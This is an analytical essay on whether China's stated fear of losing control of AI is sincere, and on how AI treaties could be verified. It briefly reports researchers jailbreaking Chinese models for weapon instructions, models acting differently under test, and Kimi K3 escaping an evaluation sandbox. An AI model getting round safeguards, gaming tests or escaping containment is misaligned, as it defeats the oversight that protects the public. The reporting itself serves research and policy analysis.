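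An observer can tell inability from indifference by looking at what else the government enforces on the same companies. If it enforces difficult rules when it cares about them, inability is a less likely explanation. But the rules being compared should be about equally hard to enforce. An inspector can easily see whether a chatbot repeats a banned slogan, while finding out whether a model could copy itself to another computer takes rare skills.

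Secrecy hides evidence of sincerity as well as pretence. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. This is difficult with AI because, as Patell and Guest explain, inspectors would have to check the abilities of known systems and also rule out secret ones. That second task might require tracking much of a country's computing power. A hostile government could use that access to steal model weights or choose which data centres to attack.

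Sincere governments therefore often avoid the most convincing signals. Yoder points out that this makes pretence easier, because insincere governments only have to match the weaker signals that sincere ones are willing to send. For example, if every government offers a voluntary pledge and none offers inspections, the pledge doesn't help anyone tell the sincere governments from the insincere ones.

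Better inspection methods would make a refusal stronger evidence of insincerity. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data. Suppose 85% of sincere governments would accept verified limits with such methods, while only 10% of insincere ones still would. A refusal would then lower the estimated probability that a government is sincere from 40% to 10%, instead of to 23%. Dong also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an honest government could pass an inspection with a dangerous model.

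A divided government can seem insincere even if nobody is pretending. The division may be between ministries, or between a government and the experts it supports. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the Chinese government backs CnAISDA, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The experts involved could still be worried about catastrophe, and an observer who met only them would then probably overestimate how worried the government was.

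Decisions are better evidence of what a government believes than speeches are. A government doesn't share experts' worry about AI if the people who can stop a training run, approve a budget or sign a treaty overrule those experts every time.

Finally, a government can learn what outsiders look for and fake it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) points out that once AI companies know people treat some act as a sign of good conduct, they have a reason to perform the act without the good conduct. Similarly, if foreigners took a safety institute as proof of sincere fear, insincere governments would open safety institutes. They could also leak worried memos written for the purpose.

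In the example with 100 governments, suppose that some insincere governments learned to hide forbidden work from inspectors, and the share of all insincere governments that accepted verified limits rose from 10% to 30%. The chance that a government that accepted the limits was sincere would then fall from 80% to 57%. Inspectors could reverse some of that fall by changing their methods and visiting without notice.

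Rosenstock distinguishes signals that people design from those that arise as by-products of other work. By-products are harder to fake because a government seldom produces them with foreign observers in mind. Old budgets, job advertisements and purchasing records can show whether the government was paying people to study loss of control before anyone was checking.

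## What does the evidence say about China's professed concern?

China's government has warned about losing control of AI since at least 2023, and its warnings have become more specific and more alarming. It has done much less to make Chinese companies guard against the danger. People tend to believe or doubt that Beijing is sincere depending on whether they look mainly at the warnings or at the companies.

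### What officials have said since 2023

The earliest clear warning about loss of control in MIRI's collection of Chinese statements is from July 2023. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The United States had restricted chip sales to China nine months earlier, so China already had something to gain from such a warning.

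Other diplomatic statements were vaguer. In October 2023 the foreign ministry supported talks on setting up a body to govern AI within the United Nations framework. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that nobody deals with. A government that worried only about weapons or lost jobs could have made either statement.

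China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has been more specific. Under its guidance, the standards committee TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee would not rule out in it a future AI that acquired outside resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The second version, released a year later, added that this might follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

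Experts who explained the second version of the framework to Chinese readers gave two reasons for it. One, according to The Straits Times, was to guard against risks to human survival and development. The other, quoted by the China Media Project, was to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Both may be true, in which case the framework is an example of mixed motives.

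In February 2026 People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, published an argument from Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that it would be better to slow down slightly and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush humanity into a disaster from which it could not recover. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carries a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's own. Zeng had already signed a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments, so the editors must have known roughly what he would say, and they are very unlikely to have printed an opinion that the Party had forbidden. But Zeng put particular responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology, which would also suit a government that wanted the Americans to slow down.

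In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments had to keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, he then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a veiled criticism of American chip controls. MIRI quotes his warning about loss of control but omits this criticism.

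It isn't certain what Xi meant by "loss of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, says that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. It adds that in ordinary Chinese the term can mean that a machine stops working as intended or that people lose the power to direct it. A faulty factory robot would fit the first meaning. Xi's reference to the speed of AI's progress suggests he meant something larger, but he didn't describe it.

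Xi had asked for much the same measures at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024. Foreigners can read summaries of these meetings, so the statements aren't evidence of what leaders say in private, but they do show that Xi didn't invent the policy for a foreign audience in Shanghai.

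The regulator updated its framework again on 14 September 2026. According to Mint, it wrote in the new version that AI was increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive. It described these as things AI was already beginning to do, whereas in earlier versions it had described AI that copies itself and seeks power as a future possibility.

### The *Qiushi* article

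*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning on 16 November 2026 about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would improve so quickly that people could no longer keep up. AI might then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the summary in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

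*Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so the article is better evidence of real concern than another speech at the United Nations would be. A government that professed fear only to impress foreigners would have little reason to alarm its own officials. The article also makes it harder to argue that Beijing is worried only about deepfakes and political rumours.

Readers disagree about how official the warning was. jacquesthibs notes that some may take it as the journal's own view. The warning didn't call for slowing down. The Chinese term is looser than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst". But the journal had already covered the subject in July, when it published *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, a commentary under a pen name.

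The November article came out on the same day that Washington tightened its chip controls, but the journal appears on the 1st and 16th of every month, so its editors didn't choose the date to answer the new rules. Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later, though, and the editors could have chosen the subject with that summit in mind.

### What the two governments wrote down in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi had agreed to work together on AI risks two months before Shenzhen. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments afterwards announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Trump added that the United States was "not going to be putting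 on brakes".

The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The written accounts of the meeting differ from what American officials later said the two had agreed about AI.

| Who | What they said about AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control | Written |
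| Trump, the next day | He and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" | Spoken to the press |
| Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | Spoken to the broadcaster CNBC |

Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), describes a proposal by Xi, not an agreement. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement that Bessent described. The White House had not published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared, probably a day or so after the meeting.

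Beijing may have stayed silent about Bessent's claim because Xi agreed to less than Bessent said, because he agreed but preferred not to publish it, or because the two men left the details to their officials. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A written promise to keep humans involved would therefore have required China to give something up, and would have been better evidence of concern than a remark on American television.

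The two countries had made a narrower written promise before. When Xi met Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and it came with no inspections.

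Even a firm agreement on military decisions would cover only part of the problem, because an officer who approves every missile launch can't stop a model from escaping a company's data centre. The incident channel announced in September is more relevant, because two governments that feared an escape would want a quick way to warn each other, though it would also be useful to governments that feared only hackers.

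### Binding rules on content, advice on control

China regulates AI in detail, but its binding rules mostly concern the content AI systems show the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national measures that forbid a long list of content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

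A technical standard sets out how to test such a service. It lists 31 risks, including violations of socialist values, discrimination, infringement of people's rights and theft of business secrets. Under the 2024 version, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those they sampled. A chatbot also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The standard also advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it included no test for this.

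The 2023 measures don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses internally without offering it to the public. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to control content, since a chatbot that nobody outside the company can use won't spread political rumours. It makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent loss of control, because a model could escape before its release, and companies would probably use AI to build better AI internally first. A government concerned mainly with that danger would have started by regulating internal development.

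Chinese officials have so far mostly given advice on loss of control, and their frameworks are voluntary. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers are to get better at finding, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They are the most practical Chinese measure on loss of control to date, but such guidelines normally carry no penalties of their own.

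Outside testing is optional too. Chinese standards allow developers to hire third parties to assess their models, according to The Straits Times. The New York Times, as summarised by United Daily News, reports that no Chinese law requires companies to test for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons.

China may pass a wider AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. This is weak evidence that a law is near, because China's cabinet had already put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

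The contrast between the two sets of rules is moderate evidence against Beijing's sincerity. It shows that Chinese regulators can impose detailed tests on AI companies when they want to. Testing for loss of control is harder than checking answers about politics, and experts everywhere still disagree about how to do it. But regulators could have required companies to run existing tests and report the results.

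### What Chinese companies test and build

Only five of China's ten leading AI companies published safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to figures from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, reported by United Daily News. The other five may have tested their models without publishing anything. The figure also does not show how many of the published results concerned loss of control, since a safety evaluation could test only for bias or dangerous advice.

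Some publicly backed bodies also test models. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says these groups test for harm to China's image as well as for catastrophic dangers, such as help with dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

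The China Media Project got past Chinese safeguards in five minutes with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Its researchers used the trick to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon from DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model. OpenAI had long since blocked the trick, and it closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. Figures in DeepSeek's own technical papers show that users could break its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models. These failures are serious, but they concern people misusing AI, so they reveal little about what Chinese leaders think of machines escaping control.

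Chinese companies' work on self-improving AI is better evidence. According to Mint, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on self-improving AI. In November, jacquesthibs reported that Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Leading Chinese companies were talking openly about building AI that might cause an intelligence explosion while *Qiushi* was warning officials about one.

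Mint reports that Chinese officials were alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, and pushed domestic companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had done so. The officials' fear was probably sincere, but they feared Mythos as an American weapon rather than as uncontrollable AI.

Chan's explanation, that Chinese policymakers think the danger is distant, may account for this record. Several engineers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed far off while they were trailing the Americans by months. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Tang also promised to spend heavily on "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. Whether Z.ai spends that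 money will be better evidence of its intentions than the promise.

Chinese models are now capable enough to cause worrying incidents of their own. In August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that Britain's AI Security Institute had set up to contain it during tests. If China's regulator required Moonshot to explain what happened and fix the problem before releasing another model, it would be treating loss of control the way it already treats forbidden content.

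### Different readings of the record

Singer, Elmgren and Guest studied CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and his colleagues think these experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mainly to gain a place in global discussions. They saw few signs that CnAISDA would test models in China, and noted that it had not yet produced substantial safety policies there.

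They also said in advance what would change their minds. In June 2025 they named the next month's World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of whether top leaders would engage seriously with the dangers of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments would follow. At that conference Premier Li Qiang touched on human control when he proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, but he didn't announce limits on dangerous models or compulsory tests for them. A year later Xi spoke about loss of control more directly, but again no binding rule followed. By that test, China's leaders have engaged more seriously but have made few commitments.

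MIRI offers the most hopeful reading, concluding from its collection of statements that China has long been willing to cooperate on AI governance. But MIRI wants a treaty and set out to gather encouraging statements, so the collection can't show how typical they are. Five of its twelve entries concern scientists and other experts, whom the government can overrule. In the passages MIRI quotes for the seven entries that concern the government, only Zhang's and Xi's warnings are clearly about AI escaping control. The collection does show that Chinese officials have mentioned the danger.

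Alex Colville of the China Media Project is much more sceptical. He points out that China's first national AI plan, published in 2017, listed greater international standing as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. A year later Xi described AI as a "strategic lever" for competing in technology. Colville argues that a reassuring image abroad may serve the government's wider aims for AI, and that foreigners shouldn't assume the government shares Chinese scientists' priorities. He doesn't accuse individual scientists of pretending.

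Colville's strongest point is that local officials in China have long ignored safety and environmental rules to meet Beijing's economic targets. He cites a company that said safety was a priority and planned to put 70,000 self-driving vehicles on Chinese roads by 2027. One of its test vehicles then ran over two pedestrians. National leaders could sincerely want AI companies to be careful and still fail to make them so. This gives more reason to doubt that Chinese safety policy works than to think that Xi is pretending.

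Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in Beijing to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety, but that doesn't settle whether its fear is real. A frightened government can still break a promise if it thinks its rival will cheat or that the inspectors are spies. Past agreements only partly support his doubts. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China's government would not steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Such attacks seemed to fall at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. On the other hand, China announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1996 and has largely kept to it, though Washington has accused it of secret small tests.

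Sarah Sun, who founded a Chinese AI safety group, told the New York Times that Dario Amodei made warnings about AI look like an excuse to contain China when he combined his own warning with demands for chip controls. If she is right, Chinese officials who worry about losing control of AI may now find it harder to say so, and their silence would be poor evidence that they aren't worried.

### How China does on the tests

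The tests that need only public documents have given mixed results, and nobody has yet run the ones that would reveal most.

| Test | China's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do officials give the same warning at home as abroad? | Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the regulator's frameworks and *Qiushi* all address Chinese readers | Passed for published texts; private ones are unknown |
| Would its proposals restrict China as well as its rivals? | It wants common rules through the United Nations but proposes few actual limits on anyone | Unclear |
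| Does it restrict its own laboratories? | It binds them on content and mostly advises them on loss of control | Mostly failed |
| Does it accept limits where its own companies are strong? | It mentions the risks of open models but continues to promote them | Mostly failed |
| Has it given a costly signal? | It has offered no inspections and no deposit that it would lose by cheating | Not passed |
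| Would it accept verified limits offered without other conditions? | Nobody has made the offer | Never run |
| Would it stay cautious if it took the lead? | It is still behind | Never run |

China's failure to make its open models safer shows that safety comes second to spreading Chinese technology, but not that its worry about AI is feigned. Colville argues that making the models safer would probably mean making them harder to get, which would conflict with a strategy that Xi has publicly supported. China favours open models largely for commercial reasons, and many Western researchers who worry about AI also support them.

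A government that sincerely feared loss of control might still refuse to restrict its own companies while its rival's companies carried on, and the United States has no compulsory federal tests for this danger either. That could excuse China for not stopping Z.ai's project, but it is a weaker excuse for not requiring Z.ai to test its models for dangerous abilities and report the results, which would take the company little time.

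### Which motive fits best

The record fits poorly with the theory that China professes concern in order to slow the United States. Beijing asks for rules but not for a slower pace, and it objected when Amodei proposed one. Even *Qiushi*'s most alarming article did not call for a slowdown. Protecting a lead can't explain the warnings either, because China has no lead except perhaps in open models, and there it has promoted access instead of using fear to restrict it.

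Domestic political gain explains much of what China says about AI but little of what it says about loss of control. Chen Yixin's essay on AI threats served his ministry's interests, and Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that it didn't mention human extinction. Officials gain less from warning about uncontrollable AI, because it suggests that the Party might fail. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, asked in the New York Times how anyone could persuade a Party with such power over society to fear an AI running inside a computer.

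The strongest strategic explanation is that China wants standing abroad. This explains why CnAISDA represents China at foreign meetings but doesn't seem designed to test models. It also explains the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025 as a source of rules for AI, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Finally, it explains why China pairs fine statements with weak duties, since a government can earn praise for a framework without making anyone obey it.

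A desire for foreign praise explains the domestic record less well. Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the guidelines on agents and the *Qiushi* article were all aimed first at officials and companies in China. The government gave up little by issuing them, so they can't prove that it is afraid. But a government that wanted only foreign praise would have had little reason to keep adding to them, or to tell its own officials that AI might threaten human survival.

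A mix of real concern and a desire for standing therefore fits the record somewhat better than a desire for standing alone. Chinese leaders probably regard loss of control as a real but fairly distant danger, and they rank it below economic growth, political stability and catching up with the United States. They also like the influence they gain by talking about it. This is a judgement about the leadership as a whole, and some officials and scientists are surely much more worried than others.

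Z.ai's project could test that judgement. If the company gets close to AI that improves itself, Chinese leaders can no longer treat the danger as distant. Officials who believed the warning in *Qiushi* would at least want inspectors inside the company, even if they let the work continue because American laboratories were doing the same. Officials who cared only about standing would probably congratulate Z.ai and publish another version of the framework.

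## How much does it matter whether the alarm is sincere?

Foreign governments have to respond to China's warnings about AI long before anyone can be sure what its leaders believe. If they engage with China, for instance by negotiating limits, they may end up trusting a government that is feigning fear and will secretly break the agreement while enjoying its benefits. If they dismiss the warnings and carry on, they may turn away a sincere government and lose a chance to prevent a disaster that both sides feared.

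### Comparing the two mistakes

How sure a government should be before it engages depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engaging with a government that is pretending does 20 units of harm, dismissing a sincere one does 80, and a correct choice does none. If p is the chance that the other government is sincere, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − p) from engaging and 80 × p from dismissing. The two are equal when p is 20%, so engaging is better whenever sincerity is more than 20% likely. At 40%, the expected harm is 12 from engaging and 32 from dismissing.

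The general rule is:

lowest chance of sincerity at which to engage = cost of trusting a pretender ÷ (cost of trusting a pretender + cost of dismissing a sincere government)

Verification reduces the harm from trusting a pretender, because inspectors can catch one before it gains much. If they prevented three-quarters of that harm, it would fall from 20 to 5, and negotiating would be worthwhile if the chance that the alarm was sincere were above about 6%. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that the other government was sincere should still negotiate.

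People who worry more about falling behind a rival than about losing control of AI would rank the two harms in the opposite order and reach very different answers.

| Verification | Threshold if dismissing a sincere government is worse (80 against 20) | Threshold if trusting a pretender is worse (80 against 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| Prevents half the harm from a pretender | 11% | 67% |
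| Prevents three-quarters of it | 6% | 50% |

Two officials could agree that a rival had a 40% chance of being sincere and still disagree about whether to negotiate, because they disagree about how much harm a wrong decision would do. Some arguments about whether China is pretending are probably about that harm.

A government's willingness to accept verification can also change the estimate of its sincerity. In the earlier example with 100 governments, those that accepted verified limits had an 80% chance of being sincere. That would satisfy even the more suspicious official, as long as the checks prevented at least half the harm.

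The losses from misjudging sincerity also depend on what the governments are negotiating. A hotline for AI accidents gives a government that is feigning fear almost no advantage. If trusting such a government meant a loss of only 1, a hotline would be worth having at any chance of sincerity above about 1%. A treaty that stopped the most advanced AI training would need much better evidence of sincerity or much better inspections.

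Good inspections also make a government's private beliefs less important, because even a pretender may comply if it expects inspectors to catch it.

### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat, argue that nobody can verify an AI agreement. According to the part of their article that Claude largely wrote, inspectors who count equipment would see no change when a model switches from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign, and existing chip controls already leak. A Reuters review of public tenders, for instance, found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

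This is a strong objection to any treaty about how people use AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, largely concede it. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and AI will spread through the whole economy. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. Developing it would require the largest data centres, and no country's economy would depend on it yet.

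The best recent reply to the objection is to monitor the chips instead of the models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider how inspectors could enforce agreements that restrict what anyone may do with large amounts of computing power. In declared data centres, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could have the whole site shut down.

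Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Chips that a government already has and chooses to hide are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

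Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite images easily reveal undeclared data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites detect them reliably only above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many H100s would take nine to ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion rule controlled model weights. A cheat willing to wait that long could therefore train a fairly large model in a building that satellites might miss. The problem will get worse as better methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

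Other researchers are trying to close such gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research itself, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence of what a cluster of chips is doing from the data that passes in and out. The method doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which would help because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a monitoring chip made by the other.

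Dodge and Hochberg are therefore too pessimistic about large training projects, at least for now. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible and leave out the legal, commercial and political obstacles. Either government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its best laboratories.

### How insincere promises can bind a government

A government may also have to act on words it didn't mean. In 2001 the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used this idea to explain why the European Union agreed to admit former communist countries even though many members expected to lose by it.

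During the Cold War, Western European leaders often said that their community was open to the whole continent. They didn't have to act on this while the Soviet Union controlled the East. After 1989 the Eastern countries asked to join, and the existing members at first offered them only association agreements. The members could have stopped there, because the Eastern countries had little to bargain with.

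Eastern leaders and their Western supporters reminded governments of their old promises. They pointed out that the founding treaty let any European state apply, and that Spain and Portugal had been admitted mainly for political reasons. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained of governments that made tearful speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday. The reluctant members found it embarrassing to object openly, and they accepted the goal of enlargement in 1993. By 2007, ten former communist countries had joined.

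Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. He claims that the reluctant governments could no longer oppose enlargement without seeming to betray values they had professed for decades, not that they changed their minds. Entrapment works best when a government has publicly endorsed a clear rule and cares about its standing among others who share it.

In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) find that the theory still holds up well but has important limits. One contributor, Sandra Lavenex, argues that European governments have often not followed their professed values in their treatment of refugees from outside Europe. Leuffen asks whether entrapment can work at all in countries that are neither Western nor democratic. Thomas Risse partly answers this by noting that even autocrats have to justify their policies to audiences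 at home and abroad.

These limits matter for AI because the United States and China don't belong to a community like the European Union, and neither needs the other's approval in the same way. "Human control" is also a much vaguer promise than membership. A government could claim to keep it as long as someone could switch a machine off.

### The Soviet signature at Helsinki

The Soviet Union is a harder test of the idea, since it shared few political values with the West. In August 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act with 34 other states. Soviet leaders mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they agreed to a passage on human rights. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled Foreign Minister Gromyko reassuring worried colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house.

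They had some reason for confidence. In *The Helsinki Effect*, a review of a book by Daniel Thomas, LeBlanc (2002) notes that the Final Act also contained a principle of non-intervention in other countries' internal affairs. Most people at the time assumed that this principle would take precedence if the two conflicted.

But people in the communist countries treated the passage on human rights as a real commitment. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and the following year Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. Western diplomats raised such complaints at a series of follow-up meetings. Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Helsinki norms contributed directly to the end of communism, partly by giving opposition movements a common platform.

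At first, the promise did little to protect the people who relied on it. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, a court sent him to a labour camp, and the few members of his group who were still free disbanded it in 1982. Conditions improved greatly only under Gorbachev, who also faced a failing economy and chose not to use force to keep Eastern Europe communist. It is hard to say how much would have changed without the Final Act.

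Entrapment may also be too slow for AI. Soviet dissidents suffered greatly, but they could wait ten years for a promise to take effect. A dangerous model might escape within that time. The dissidents also knew when the police had broken the promise, because the police had come for them or their friends. Most citizens can't tell whether a laboratory is training a forbidden model, although some of its employees can.

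Even so, foreign governments have a reason to publicly treat Xi's warning about loss of control as sincere. Chinese scientists who want compulsory safety tests can now quote their own president, which is much safer than quoting an American. If Washington called the warning a lie, Xi's words would be less useful to them. But Katzke and Futerman are right that a public statement is a fairly weak commitment. They doubt that any realistic promise could restrain a state that thought its survival was at stake.

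### Which fear is behind a threat of sabotage?

Sincerity matters most when governments have neither inspections nor a promise they trust, and try to restrain each other with threats. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that raced for overwhelming power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and in the extreme case fire missiles at them.

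A state might threaten to attack a rival because it fears the rival will lose control of its AI, or because it fears the rival will keep control and dominate everyone else. Either fear could make the threat credible, so deterrence can work even if nobody knows which fear motivates it. But the rival needs to know which it is to work out what it would have to change to avoid an attack.

A state that mainly feared domination by a rival would presumably often cite the more acceptable fear of losing control of AI. If it destroyed one of the rival's data centres, it could then claim to have acted for everybody, including neutral countries and the rival's own citizens.

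Suppose a government fears domination by a rival but claims to fear an AI accident. A rival that believed the claim would probably offer better safety, perhaps by bringing in outside testers or building stronger barriers against escape. These steps would help calm a government that really feared an accident, but they wouldn't calm this one and might alarm it further, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon.

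| What the rival offers | Effect on fear of losing control | Effect on fear of domination |
|---|---|---|
| To make its AI easier to control | Reduces it | Leaves it unchanged or increases it |
| To share the AI's profits and decisions about its use | Changes it little | Reduces it |
| To give other states their own copies | May increase it, since more people could make a mistake | Reduces it |
| To stop the project under inspection | Reduces it | Reduces it |

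If the rival paid for better safety and suffered sabotage anyway, it would probably conclude that all talk of losing control was an excuse. It might then ignore the next warning, even from a government that meant it. The opposite mistake, assuming that every warning is really about domination, is also dangerous. A rival that made it might offer a share of the profits to a government that was terrified of an accident, and then face an attack it didn't expect.

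The two fears also lead a state to object to different projects. A state afraid of losing control would worry about any laboratory that let AI systems design their successors with little supervision, even in a country well behind the leaders. If it feared domination instead, it would worry about a large lead, however carefully the leader ran its laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate, so that nobody misreads an attack. A state that misstated its fear would leave its rival unsure which projects would provoke an attack.

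A rival could test which fear was real by offering strict safety measures without slowing its progress. If the threatening state then began complaining about the size of the lead, it had probably feared domination all along, at least partly. But a state might also reject the offer because it doubted that the measures would work. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control would be likely if AI systems carried out all AI research at full speed.

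Their long-term proposal would address both fears. They suggest that states might eventually let AI systems improve themselves slowly, under international supervision, if those states kept the risk very low and agreed how to share the benefits. A government would then have less need to know which fear its rival was hiding.

### Whether shared danger is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would stop voluntarily, because armed forces want the abilities that make AI dangerous. They expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think the danger itself gives states a reason to hold back.

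Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that people who want a race usually share: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, a race could provoke a rival to attack before it lost. The race would also leave too little time to learn how to control the AI, and even a successful American project would give a few people enough power to overwhelm democratic institutions.

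Each state would then prefer that neither built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps the last two figures, but only this order fits their argument.)

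Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better if q is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 to each state instead of 10, q would have to exceed 50%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification can be far from perfect if both governments see a race as disastrous.

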